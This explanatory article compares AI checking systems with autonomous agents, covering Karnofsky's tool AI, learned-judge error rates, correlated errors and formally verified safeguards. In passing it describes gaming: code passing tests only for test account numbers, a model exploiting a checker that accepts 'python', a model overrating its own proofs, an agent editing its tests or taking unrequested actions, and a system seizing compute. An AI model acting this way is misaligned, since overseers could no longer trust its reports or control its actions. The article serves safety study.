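# AI systems that check and measure compared with open-ended AI agents

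## What separates a checking system from an agent

A checking system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that tests, measures or estimates something and reports the result, while people set the goal and decide what to do. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, chooses its own steps and carries them out through software or machines. A program that accepts or rejects a mathematical proof is a checking system, as is a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. A coding assistant that receives a complaint about a website, finds the fault, rewrites the code and publishes the new version is an agent.

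"Agent" is the more contested term. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found no accepted definition. They note that OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. To choose which products to catalogue in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required some independence from the user, the ability to pursue a broad goal through subgoals, direct effects on the outside world, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice this meant at least three uses of a software tool without step-by-step guidance, and permission to change things on a computer. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) emphasizes a loop in which the system gathers context, acts, observes the outcome, and repeats.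 This loop is probably the most useful criterion for identifying an agent, because it means that the result of one step shapes the next without a person in between.

Where a system falls between the two designs depends on who sets the goals, who searches for an answer, who acts on it, and what the developers reward in training. A person normally sets the top goal in either design, but an agent with a broad goal sets many smaller ones for itself, whereas the users of a checking system decide in advance what it will test. An agent also searches for an answer itself. A checking system needs a candidate from a person or from a proposer, which is the part of a system that produces candidate answers, plans or programs for a checker to test. An agent then acts on the answer, while a checking system only reports its result.

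How a system was trained is easier to overlook, because it is not obvious from what the system does on a given day. Developers can fit a model to a fixed body of data and reward it only for matching that data. Or they can let it produce outputs and adjust it toward those that led to better results, as in reinforcement learning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on this difference. It separates a system that predicts what agents will do from one that is itself an agent and picks its predictions for their effects. It also points out that training on human ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. So a chatbot that can only write text may still have learned from the consequences of its outputs, and a system can resemble an agent on some of the four questions but not on others.

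### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

The best-known statement of the distinction came out of a phone call on 10 May 2011 between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains their record of the call and the emails they exchanged until June. Karnofsky argued that if a computer can calculate how the world would respond to various actions, its designers can have it report the calculation instead of acting on it.

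An email of 18 May gives this as a short program. Let A be a fixed list of possible actions and D a fixed set of data. A function f predicts the outcome f(a, D) of each action a, and a function U scores that outcome by how well it meets the user's request. The program goes through the list, finds the action a* with the highest score U(f(a, D)), and reports it in the last line, report(a*).

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (May 2012), Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions. Both start by working out from the data which action would most increase some chosen quantity. The "tool" then explains the calculation to the user, including the action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, while the "agent" carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which compares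 several routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps finds routes as well as scoring them, so "tool" is a broader term than "checking system", but both differ from an agent at the second step, where they report to the user instead of acting.

Tallinn doubted that much could rest on one line of a program, since anyone could add a loop that automatically carries out the tool's best action. Karnofsky conceded that this was "probably though not definitely" trivial to do. Tallinn also worried that a powerful enough system might do harm in the first step, just by calculating, for instance if it seized computing power to answer a hard question. In the essay, Karnofsky took up a related objection, that good predictions need data and collecting data is already a kind of action.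 He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed, and can recommend collecting more and give reasons. That answers the objection for a program laid out as in the 2011 email, but it is less clear that it does so for a system whose developers never wrote the two steps separately.

Karnofsky came to take this argument more seriously. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning may make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods make it very hard to see how a system reaches its results. He still gave the tool approach some chance. The essayist Gwern Branwen gives it less in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will be both more capable and more profitable.

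Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, preferred to call Karnofsky's tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but remains potentially dangerous. Karnofsky had accepted the label in the 2011 emails but resisted it by 2012, because writers on oracles tended to picture a confined agent with its own goals. The definition covers only the system's output. It applies equally to a model that developers fitted to data and one that they rewarded for pleasing its questioners, so the question about training has to come separately.

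### Specifications and three kinds of checker

Suppose a bank runs a program that sends its customers' payments to other banks. When a connection drops, the program sends the payment again. Sometimes the first attempt had already gone through, so the customer pays twice. The bank wants the program fixed.

Somebody must first write down what a repair has to achieve. A specification states precisely what a result must satisfy, but it can be precise and still wrong. For example, a bank might require that its program never send more than one transfer for the same payment instruction. A program that sends no payments at all satisfies this rule, so the bank adds that every valid instruction must lead to a transfer within a set time, and presumably goes on to find other gaps. Karnofsky's 2012 essay quotes a comment by Wei Dai about the same problem in cryptography, where researchers have often proved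 a scheme secure and then found that the proof, or its formal definition of "secure", was wrong. Karnofsky adds that such a definition can fail to capture what the researchers had in mind, or can accurately capture an idea that was itself mistaken.

A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate. It makes a false acceptance when it accepts a bad candidate and a false rejection when it rejects a good one. If a checker accepts 6 of 200 faulty repairs, its false acceptance rate, the share of bad candidates it accepts, is 3%. A sound checker never accepts a candidate that breaks the requirement it tests, so its false acceptance rate for that requirement is zero. Soundness doesn't limit false rejections, so a checker that rejects everything is sound. It also covers only the requirement being tested, so a sound checker for the bank's first rule could accept the program that sends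 no payments.

Exact checkers apply fixed rules and always give the same verdict on the same candidate. Proof checkers and test suites are both exact checkers, but they offer very different assurance. A proof checker can verify a proof that the payment program meets its specification on every possible input, and it is sound if its own code is correct. Some exact checkers use a certificate, a mathematical object that shows a system meets its specification and is hard to find but easy to check. A test suite runs the program on a set of chosen cases, say 400, and compares the results with the right ones. Its verdict is exact for those 400 cases, but it will pass a repair that fails only on some other case.

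A learned judge is a trained model used as a checker. The bank might have a language model read each proposed repair and decide whether another engineer could maintain the code. No one has a formal definition of maintainable code, but a learned judge is useful here because it can apply requirements that people recognise but cannot state exactly. It can also make errors that nobody wrote into it, so its error rates need to be measured on the kind of candidates it will check.

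Other checking systems are instruments, which report a quantity or a probability rather than a verdict. An instrument might estimate the chance that a repaired program will fail in its first month. Its probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because an instrument that reported the average failure rate for every program would be calibrated but would not help anyone choose between programs. An instrument becomes a checker when someone sets a threshold. For example, the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose reports probabilities, and a component called a guardrail blocks an output or action if the predicted harm is above a limit.

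### One repair, three arrangements

In the first arrangement, the bank gives the job to an engineer with a checker. The engineer reads the records of failed connections and tries a simple change that makes the program drop any second payment of the same amount to the same person within a minute. The change fails the test suite because one test has a customer paying two equal bills in a row. The engineer then gives each instruction a permanent number so that the receiving bank can recognise a repeat. This version passes, and the engineer reads it over once more before releasing it.

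If a language model acts as the proposer instead, it might write 500 repairs overnight, of which the test suite rejects all but 4. The engineer chooses among those in the morning, so a person still makes the decision, and the search takes much less work. But more now depends on the test suite, which is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal people care about. With 500 attempts, there is a greater chance that one passes by gaming the measure, that is, by scoring well in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a repair could check for the account numbers that appear in the tests and behave correctly only for them.

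In the third arrangement, the bank tells an agent to stop the double payments and gives it access to the source code, the release system and the live payment records. The agent reads the records, changes the code, runs the tests, releases the new version, watches for further double payments and tries again if it finds any. It can do all this at any hour. It can also do things no one listed, such as refunding customers or cutting off another bank whose connection keeps failing. The bank might welcome some of these actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls everything within an agent's reach its action space, which here includes other people's money. The tests are still there, but the agent now chooses when to run them and can edit them unless the bank has locked the files.

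Much of this is already ordinary practice. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic. That figure covers work on code, and giving an agent access to a live payment system goes considerably further.

### Degrees of autonomy

The bank could hire the same agent and keep it on a much shorter lead. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the part the user plays. Applied to the bank, the levels look like this:

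| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the bank's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The engineer hunts for the fault and asks the agent to explain a piece of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time | The engineer rewrites the retry code and leaves new tests to the agent |
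| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and works | The engineer tells the agent that a late payment is better than a double one |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or reaches a consequential action | The engineer signs off the release |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | The engineer reads in the morning what the agent did |

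Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction for organisations that use agents: an assessment of what an agent can do should inform, but not determine, how much autonomy they allow it. Among products on the market, Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" functions, sometimes in the same product, at levels 3 to 5. Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, were mostly at levels 4 and 5, and two of the five gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun.

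A checking system can have a lot of autonomy in this sense, so autonomy does not separate checking systems from agents. Feng and colleagues describe a system that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. They rate it high in autonomy and low in agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A model that scores each of the bank's payments for fraud overnight is similar, since it can only assign scores. If the bank adds a script that holds every payment scoring above 0.9, the model does not change, but a person no longer decides which payments to hold.

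## When checking is easier than doing, and how checkers err

Checking systems are most useful where an answer is much easier to check than to find. Factoring is the standard example. A laptop can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a split second, but there is no practical way to recover the primes from their product. One multiplication shows whether a proposed pair is right. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that internet security depends on this difference. Sudoku is a smaller example, since solving one involves trying many digits that don't fit, while checking a solution takes one look at each row, column and box. Nobody has proved that such gaps must exist. Whether answers that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

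Showing that a problem has no solution is usually harder, because someone who has failed to find one may not have looked hard enough. Sometimes a certificate can prove that none exists. Linear programming, a method for allocating limited resources, can produce a certificate showing that no better allocation exists. A phone can check the allocation even when finding it takes a large computer.

For other tasks, checking takes about as much work as doing, or more. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Looking up every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but testing it on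 the general population would take years.

Preparation can move a task from one group to another. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem at a glance, and with a good set of tests, nobody has to read a program line by line to see whether it works. Wei gives an example where preparation helps only partly. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the checking of answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on it. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* explains that, without a key, a bare final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard to check as the problem is to solve, because the checker has to work out the derivation. A proposer can help by supplying its derivation, but the key has to come from somebody who already knows the answer. So preparation doesn't remove the work, and it is worthwhile mainly when there are many candidates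 to check. The bank's 400 tests, for example, would be too much work to write for one repair but reasonable for 500.

Language models, too, can often recognise a right answer that they would not have produced, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds of gap: computational, as in Sudoku; aesthetic, as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it; and factual, which resembles picking a name from a list instead of recalling it. They studied the factual gap by training eight small models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and they kept the ability to confirm it for longer when training moved on to other subjects. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*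 (2025) describes a similar gap on a computational task, where models learned to check routes that visit every point of a network once but could not produce them.

When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new one and trained models on it, the models stated only the new answer, but when checking answers they still confirmed the old one too. Real updates seldom say explicitly that the old answer is now wrong, so a model that checks facts may well accept an outdated answer alongside the current one.

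### Wei's rule

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check for the purposes of training:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the checker at once;
- the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the checker can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

Wei's "verifier's law" says that AI is easiest to train on the tasks that are easiest to check, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt and a checker provides one. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons.

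As evidence, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is limited because hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so there are few to compare with. The argument from how training works is stronger.

If the rule is even roughly right, better checkers also produce stronger agents. The bank's engineers may write their test suite to catch bad repairs, but a developer can use the same suite to train a model that writes repairs, and later an agent that releases them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an experiment in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the model trained on their verdicts, while judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse. However, a more accurate judge doesn't always produce a much better model. In another study in the survey, a judge far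 more accurate than a simple answer-matching program improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Still, anyone who hopes to develop checking systems as an alternative to agents has to consider that others can use those systems to train agents.

### How many accepted answers are right

Suppose a proposer's candidates are right with probability p. The checker accepts a share t of the right ones, and its false acceptance rate is f. Of all candidates, a share pt are then right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

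pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 1% of the candidate answers to a hard task are right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 are right, and the checker accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 293 accepted answers, about 32%, are right. The checker's error rates are low, but wrong candidates outnumber right ones 99 to 1. If f, the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, is zero, every accepted answer is right, however bad the proposer.

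| Proposer's success rate (p) | False acceptance rate (f) | Share of accepted answers that are right (t = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 2% | 84% |
| 50% | 2% | 98% |

Accepting more of the right answers hardly helps. Setting t = 1 in the first row raises the share only to 34%. To reach 95% with the same proposer, the checker would have to accept at most about one in 2,000 wrong answers.

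Drawing more samples cannot fully make up for a weak proposer. With the figures in the first row, the checker accepts its first candidate after about 34 draws on average, and that candidate is wrong two times in three. Further draws add right and wrong answers to the accepted pile in the same proportion. The pile becomes more likely to contain a right answer, but the checker cannot pick that answer out because it has accepted all the others too. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, state the general result: if a system resamples until its checker accepts, its accuracy approaches the share given by the formula and goes no higher. They call the difference between this share and the proposer's success rate the verifier gain. When they let 144 pairs of models resample up to ten times, the predicted gains closely matched the actual ones.

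The formula uses one value of p, but p varies across real tasks. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that this variation makes the problem worse. They had models write short programs, used a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran the accepted programs through a much larger set of tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Even with unlimited attempts, some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy for the four models in this comparison was to stop after at most five attempts, even if computing were free.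 These models are now old and the exact numbers will have changed, but the limit holds for any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

The same imperfect checker can be much better for training than for filtering. Gupta and Joshi explain that if its mistakes are random, a right answer earns an average reward of t and a wrong one f, and in an idealised model the speed of learning depends on t − f. In the 32% example that difference is 0.93, close to the 1.0 of a perfect checker. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model's score on a set of maths problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards.

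Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Another experiment in the survey used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". A model trained against it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When a checker is used only as a filter, the proposer triggers such a flaw only by chance, but training rewards the proposer for triggering it again.

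### Measured accuracy of learned judges

Exact checkers that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. Learned judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. On one set of maths problems that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At the language model's rates, if a proposer is right 1% of the time, only about 2.5% of its accepted answers would be right. Both patterns have exceptions. One learned judge accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, and an attacker found faulty code that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of real software tasks. Some learned judges can also be fooled by very crude responses, such as a single colon.

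Accuracy depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared low-priced 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with human judgments on nine sets of material. Six of the sets show the range:

| Material | Verdict | Judges' agreement with the human label | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | Yes or no | 76–79% | – |
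| Chatbot replies on health | Yes or no | 70–80% | – |
| Long answers to general questions | Mostly levels on a scale | 65–72% | 68% from knowing only whether a person or ChatGPT wrote the answer |
| Whole conversations | Mostly levels on a scale | 47–57% | 65% for a human rater |
| Assistants' replies | Levels on a scale | 39–55% | 60% from always giving the same scores |
| Language learners' essays | Levels on a scale | 14–30% | 51% for a human rater |

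Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to match by chance than exact levels, so the first two rows are not directly comparable with the rest. The comparisons in the last column are more informative. On assistants' replies, all three judges did worse than a rule that ignores the reply. The judges mostly gave lower scores than the human raters, and part of the problem may be that the raters followed conventions nobody wrote down for the judges. That would be a fault in the instructions as much as in the judging, and a more capable judge would not necessarily fix it.

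How often a checker catches wrong answers also depends on which model produced them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen models judge each other's answers in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models tend to make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves little for a judge to notice.

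So the judge tends to accept a larger share of wrong answers when they come from a more accurate model. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and a strong one 80%, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from either. Keeping only the accepted answers would then raise the weak model's accuracy from 30% to 56%, but the strong model's only from 80% to 82%. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that checking helped weak to middling models most. Using a stronger judge only partly helps, because on the hardest problems, models that were better at solving were little better at judging.

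AI-written errors seem to be hard to catch in fact-checking as well. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models find invented citations, which is a small part of checking an essay. The models caught about 92% or more of the fakes meant to fool a checker, but only 66% to 73% of those written by GPT-5.1, one of the models tested. The GPT-5.1 figures are rough because they are based on just 90 fakes.

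### Favouring their own answers and repeating each other's mistakes

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. To separate these explanations, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how different models rank the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the average rank the other seven gave them, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from a third of a place to almost three places, and it was no smaller when the models had no scoring criteria to follow.

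Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding names is not much of a safeguard. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they would have used. The study has no verdicts from doctors yet, so it measures disagreement between judges rather than error. A judge may sometimes be right about its own answer while the others are wrong, but that would hardly explain why all eight favor their own answers.

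Self-preference does not show up in every test. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle risks to children, found no strong tendency for judges to pass responses from their own model family more often. Its judges decided whether a response was acceptable, whereas Ansari and colleagues had judges rank eight answers without ties, several of them close in quality. Small preferences can show up more easily in a ranking, though this may not be the whole explanation.

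Adding a second checker can reduce errors, but the benefit depends on how often both checkers make the same mistakes. If each has t = 0.95 and f = 0.02 and their errors are independent, both will accept a wrong answer only 0.04% of the time. The share of right answers among those that both accept rises from 32% to 96%. If the second checker instead accepts half of the wrong answers that got past the first, the share is only about 48%, and if it accepts all of them, the share doesn't rise at all.

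The evidence is closer to the bad cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem may not fade as models improve. Shared errors can also bias a judge in favor of related models, because a judge that makes a certain mistake will mark the same mistake as correct in another model's work.

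Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges has roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

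Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same problem with newer models and a different kind of judge, Jev, which returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model saved money, but this combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

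### Whether a language model can check its own work

For some years the usual answer was no, which was largely right for the models of the time. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 criticise and revise its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning tasks. In most cases the results got worse, mainly because the model rejected so many of its own right answers. Replacing the self-criticism with a sound checker improved performance substantially. Most of the gain remained even when the model got no feedback and was simply asked again until the checker accepted an answer, as the formula predicts for f = 0.

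Later models are better at correcting themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes models that recovered from errors inserted into their reasoning. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues asked five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. Averaged over the models, results improved on every benchmark. The largest gains were on a logic task with a list of explicit conditions to satisfy, where reconsidering removed about two thirds of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on this task, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On expert-level questions with no such conditions to check, another Gemini model improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%, which could be chance.

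The risk that a model will change a right answer to a wrong one now also depends on the task. Revision did this in at most 2.1% of cases on the logic problems, but in up to 13% on the reasoning and expert-knowledge tests. In a word game with no single correct move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first idea in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with making a second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than from checking.

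Models now do much of their self-checking before they give a first answer. Lu and colleagues searched models' reasoning for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. That leaves less for a separate check to find, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that reasoning models gain little from further rounds of correction. Developers can also train models directly to check their own work. The proof-writing model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) at first tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate judge found faults in them, so its developers began to reward it for assessing them accurately. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that practice at checking also made models better at solving problems, an example of Wei's rule within a single model.

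A model still accepts its own mistakes too readily. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that checking brought the smallest gains when a model checked its own answers and the largest when a model from another family checked them. Maths and logic tasks benefited most. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or a closely related model had written.

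## Checkers that rest on mathematical proof

A language model that judges another model's answer may make the same mistake the other model made. A proof checker avoids this by accepting a proof only if every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Its verdict depends only on the finished proof, however large the model that found it and however many attempts failed first. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. A person can read all of them, which nobody can do with a language model. Mathematicians can therefore rely on proofs found by AI agents that no one trusts.

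A proof can also cover infinitely many cases at once. Suppose the bank's repaired program keeps a list of instruction numbers. If an arriving instruction's number is already on the list, the program does nothing. Otherwise it sends one transfer and adds the number. The claim to prove is that every number on the list has had exactly one transfer and every other number none. This is true at the start, when the list is empty and the program has sent nothing. If it is true before an instruction arrives, it is still true afterwards, whether or not the program sends a transfer. It is therefore true after any number of instructions, in any order, which no set of 400 tests could establish. Programmers call such a claim an invariant.

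The proof treats sending a transfer and adding its number to the list as a single step. If the power fails between the two, the program restarts with the money sent but the number missing from the list, so a repeated instruction leads to a second payment. The proof contains no error, but it assumes a computer that never stops halfway through a step.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such proofs from programs to whatever an AI system affects, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that can be used to predict the effects of an output. It also needs a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the AI system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a full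 proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. No output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it, and the guarantee does not depend on how developers trained the system or whether anyone understands how it works internally.

The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. World models range from a learned simulator that no one can inspect, which is weak, to a much stronger set of causal models that experts have fully audited. Specifications range from the impressions of human raters to a complete account of everything people might want, which no one knows how to write. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10, with improvised testing at 1, and count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier can show how much of the range of possible situations it has not yet covered. A level 9 verifier gives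 a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls this kind of safeguard a gatekeeper. Experts and AI models first write the world model and the specification together, and people audit both. AI models then train a controller and search for a proof that it stays within the specification. A formally verified proof checker examines the proof, and only a controller whose proof passes goes into use. A gatekeeper can also work during operation, admitting only actions that come with a valid proof. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose relies instead on a trained model's estimate of harm.

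### A certificate worked by hand

Say a controller keeps a room full of computers near a target temperature, and let x be the number of degrees by which the room is off target. According to the world model, the controller reduces the error by a fifth every minute:

x(next) = 0.8x.

The specification is that a room that starts within 5 degrees of the target never drifts further away than that. Simulations can try only some starting temperatures, for some length of time. A certificate covers all of them. Take V = x². After one minute its value is

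V(next) = (0.8x)² = 0.64x²,

which is never more than x². V starts at 25 or less and never grows, so x stays between −5 and 5 for ever.

V is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Checking this one takes a line of algebra, but finding one for a large power grid may be too hard for any engineer. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the same ARIA programme, Nora Ammann suggests training neural networks to find them. Engineers would not have to trust the network, because a bad candidate fails the check.

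If the cooling is weaker than the engineers believed and the true factor is 1.1, a room that starts 5 degrees off is 5.5 degrees off after one minute, 6.05 after two and more than 10 after eight. Every line of the proof is still correct because the proof concerns 0.8x, so a checker would accept it again.

Engineers are seldom sure of a number like 0.8, but they can build that uncertainty into the model. If they know only that the factor lies between 0 and 0.95, V(next) is at most 0.9025x², and the same certificate works for the whole range. If the range extends to 1.1, no certificate exists, which is the right result. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything the real system can do and some things it cannot. A wide range therefore leads to false rejections of controllers that would have worked.

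Some doubt about the model usually remains, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for its effect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000 and one step a minute, this lower bound is 87% for a day and 36% for a week.

### Proofs about a model and facts about the world

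The failure of the cooling system illustrates the main objection to guaranteed safe AI, which Andrew Dickson sets out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof covers the world only as far as its symbols describe it. Dickson's chief example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool to guarantee that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the success of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even flawless software would leave most of the risk in place.

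Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a sound overapproximation can be accurate without being exact. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the real system with the model's predictions. In the cooling example, the model predicts an error of 4 degrees after the first minute, but the thermometer shows 5.5, so a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still rescue the system a step or two from now, which is much easier than proving that the main controller will behave safely for a year. This still assumes that the backup works on the real system, but the backup is simpler than the main controller.

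Dickson also wrote that supporters of the approach mostly expect to prove failure rates of 0%. In a comment, Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, rightly pointed out that the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. But such a limit depends on the world model just as a proof does.

The two sides disagree most about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues give as one example a system that verifies whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would mean simulating whole human bodies for years, whereas researchers in 2022 could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes checking only whether a virus can enter human cells, since one that cannot enter them cannot infect anyone. The verifier could test each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of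 those cells. This would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider plan is too hard for current methods. The test also would not cover sequences that someone inserts directly into human DNA, which Dickson had mentioned. Narrowing the specification makes the proof more feasible, but the proof could then rule out only one kind of danger and could not show that a sequence is harmless.

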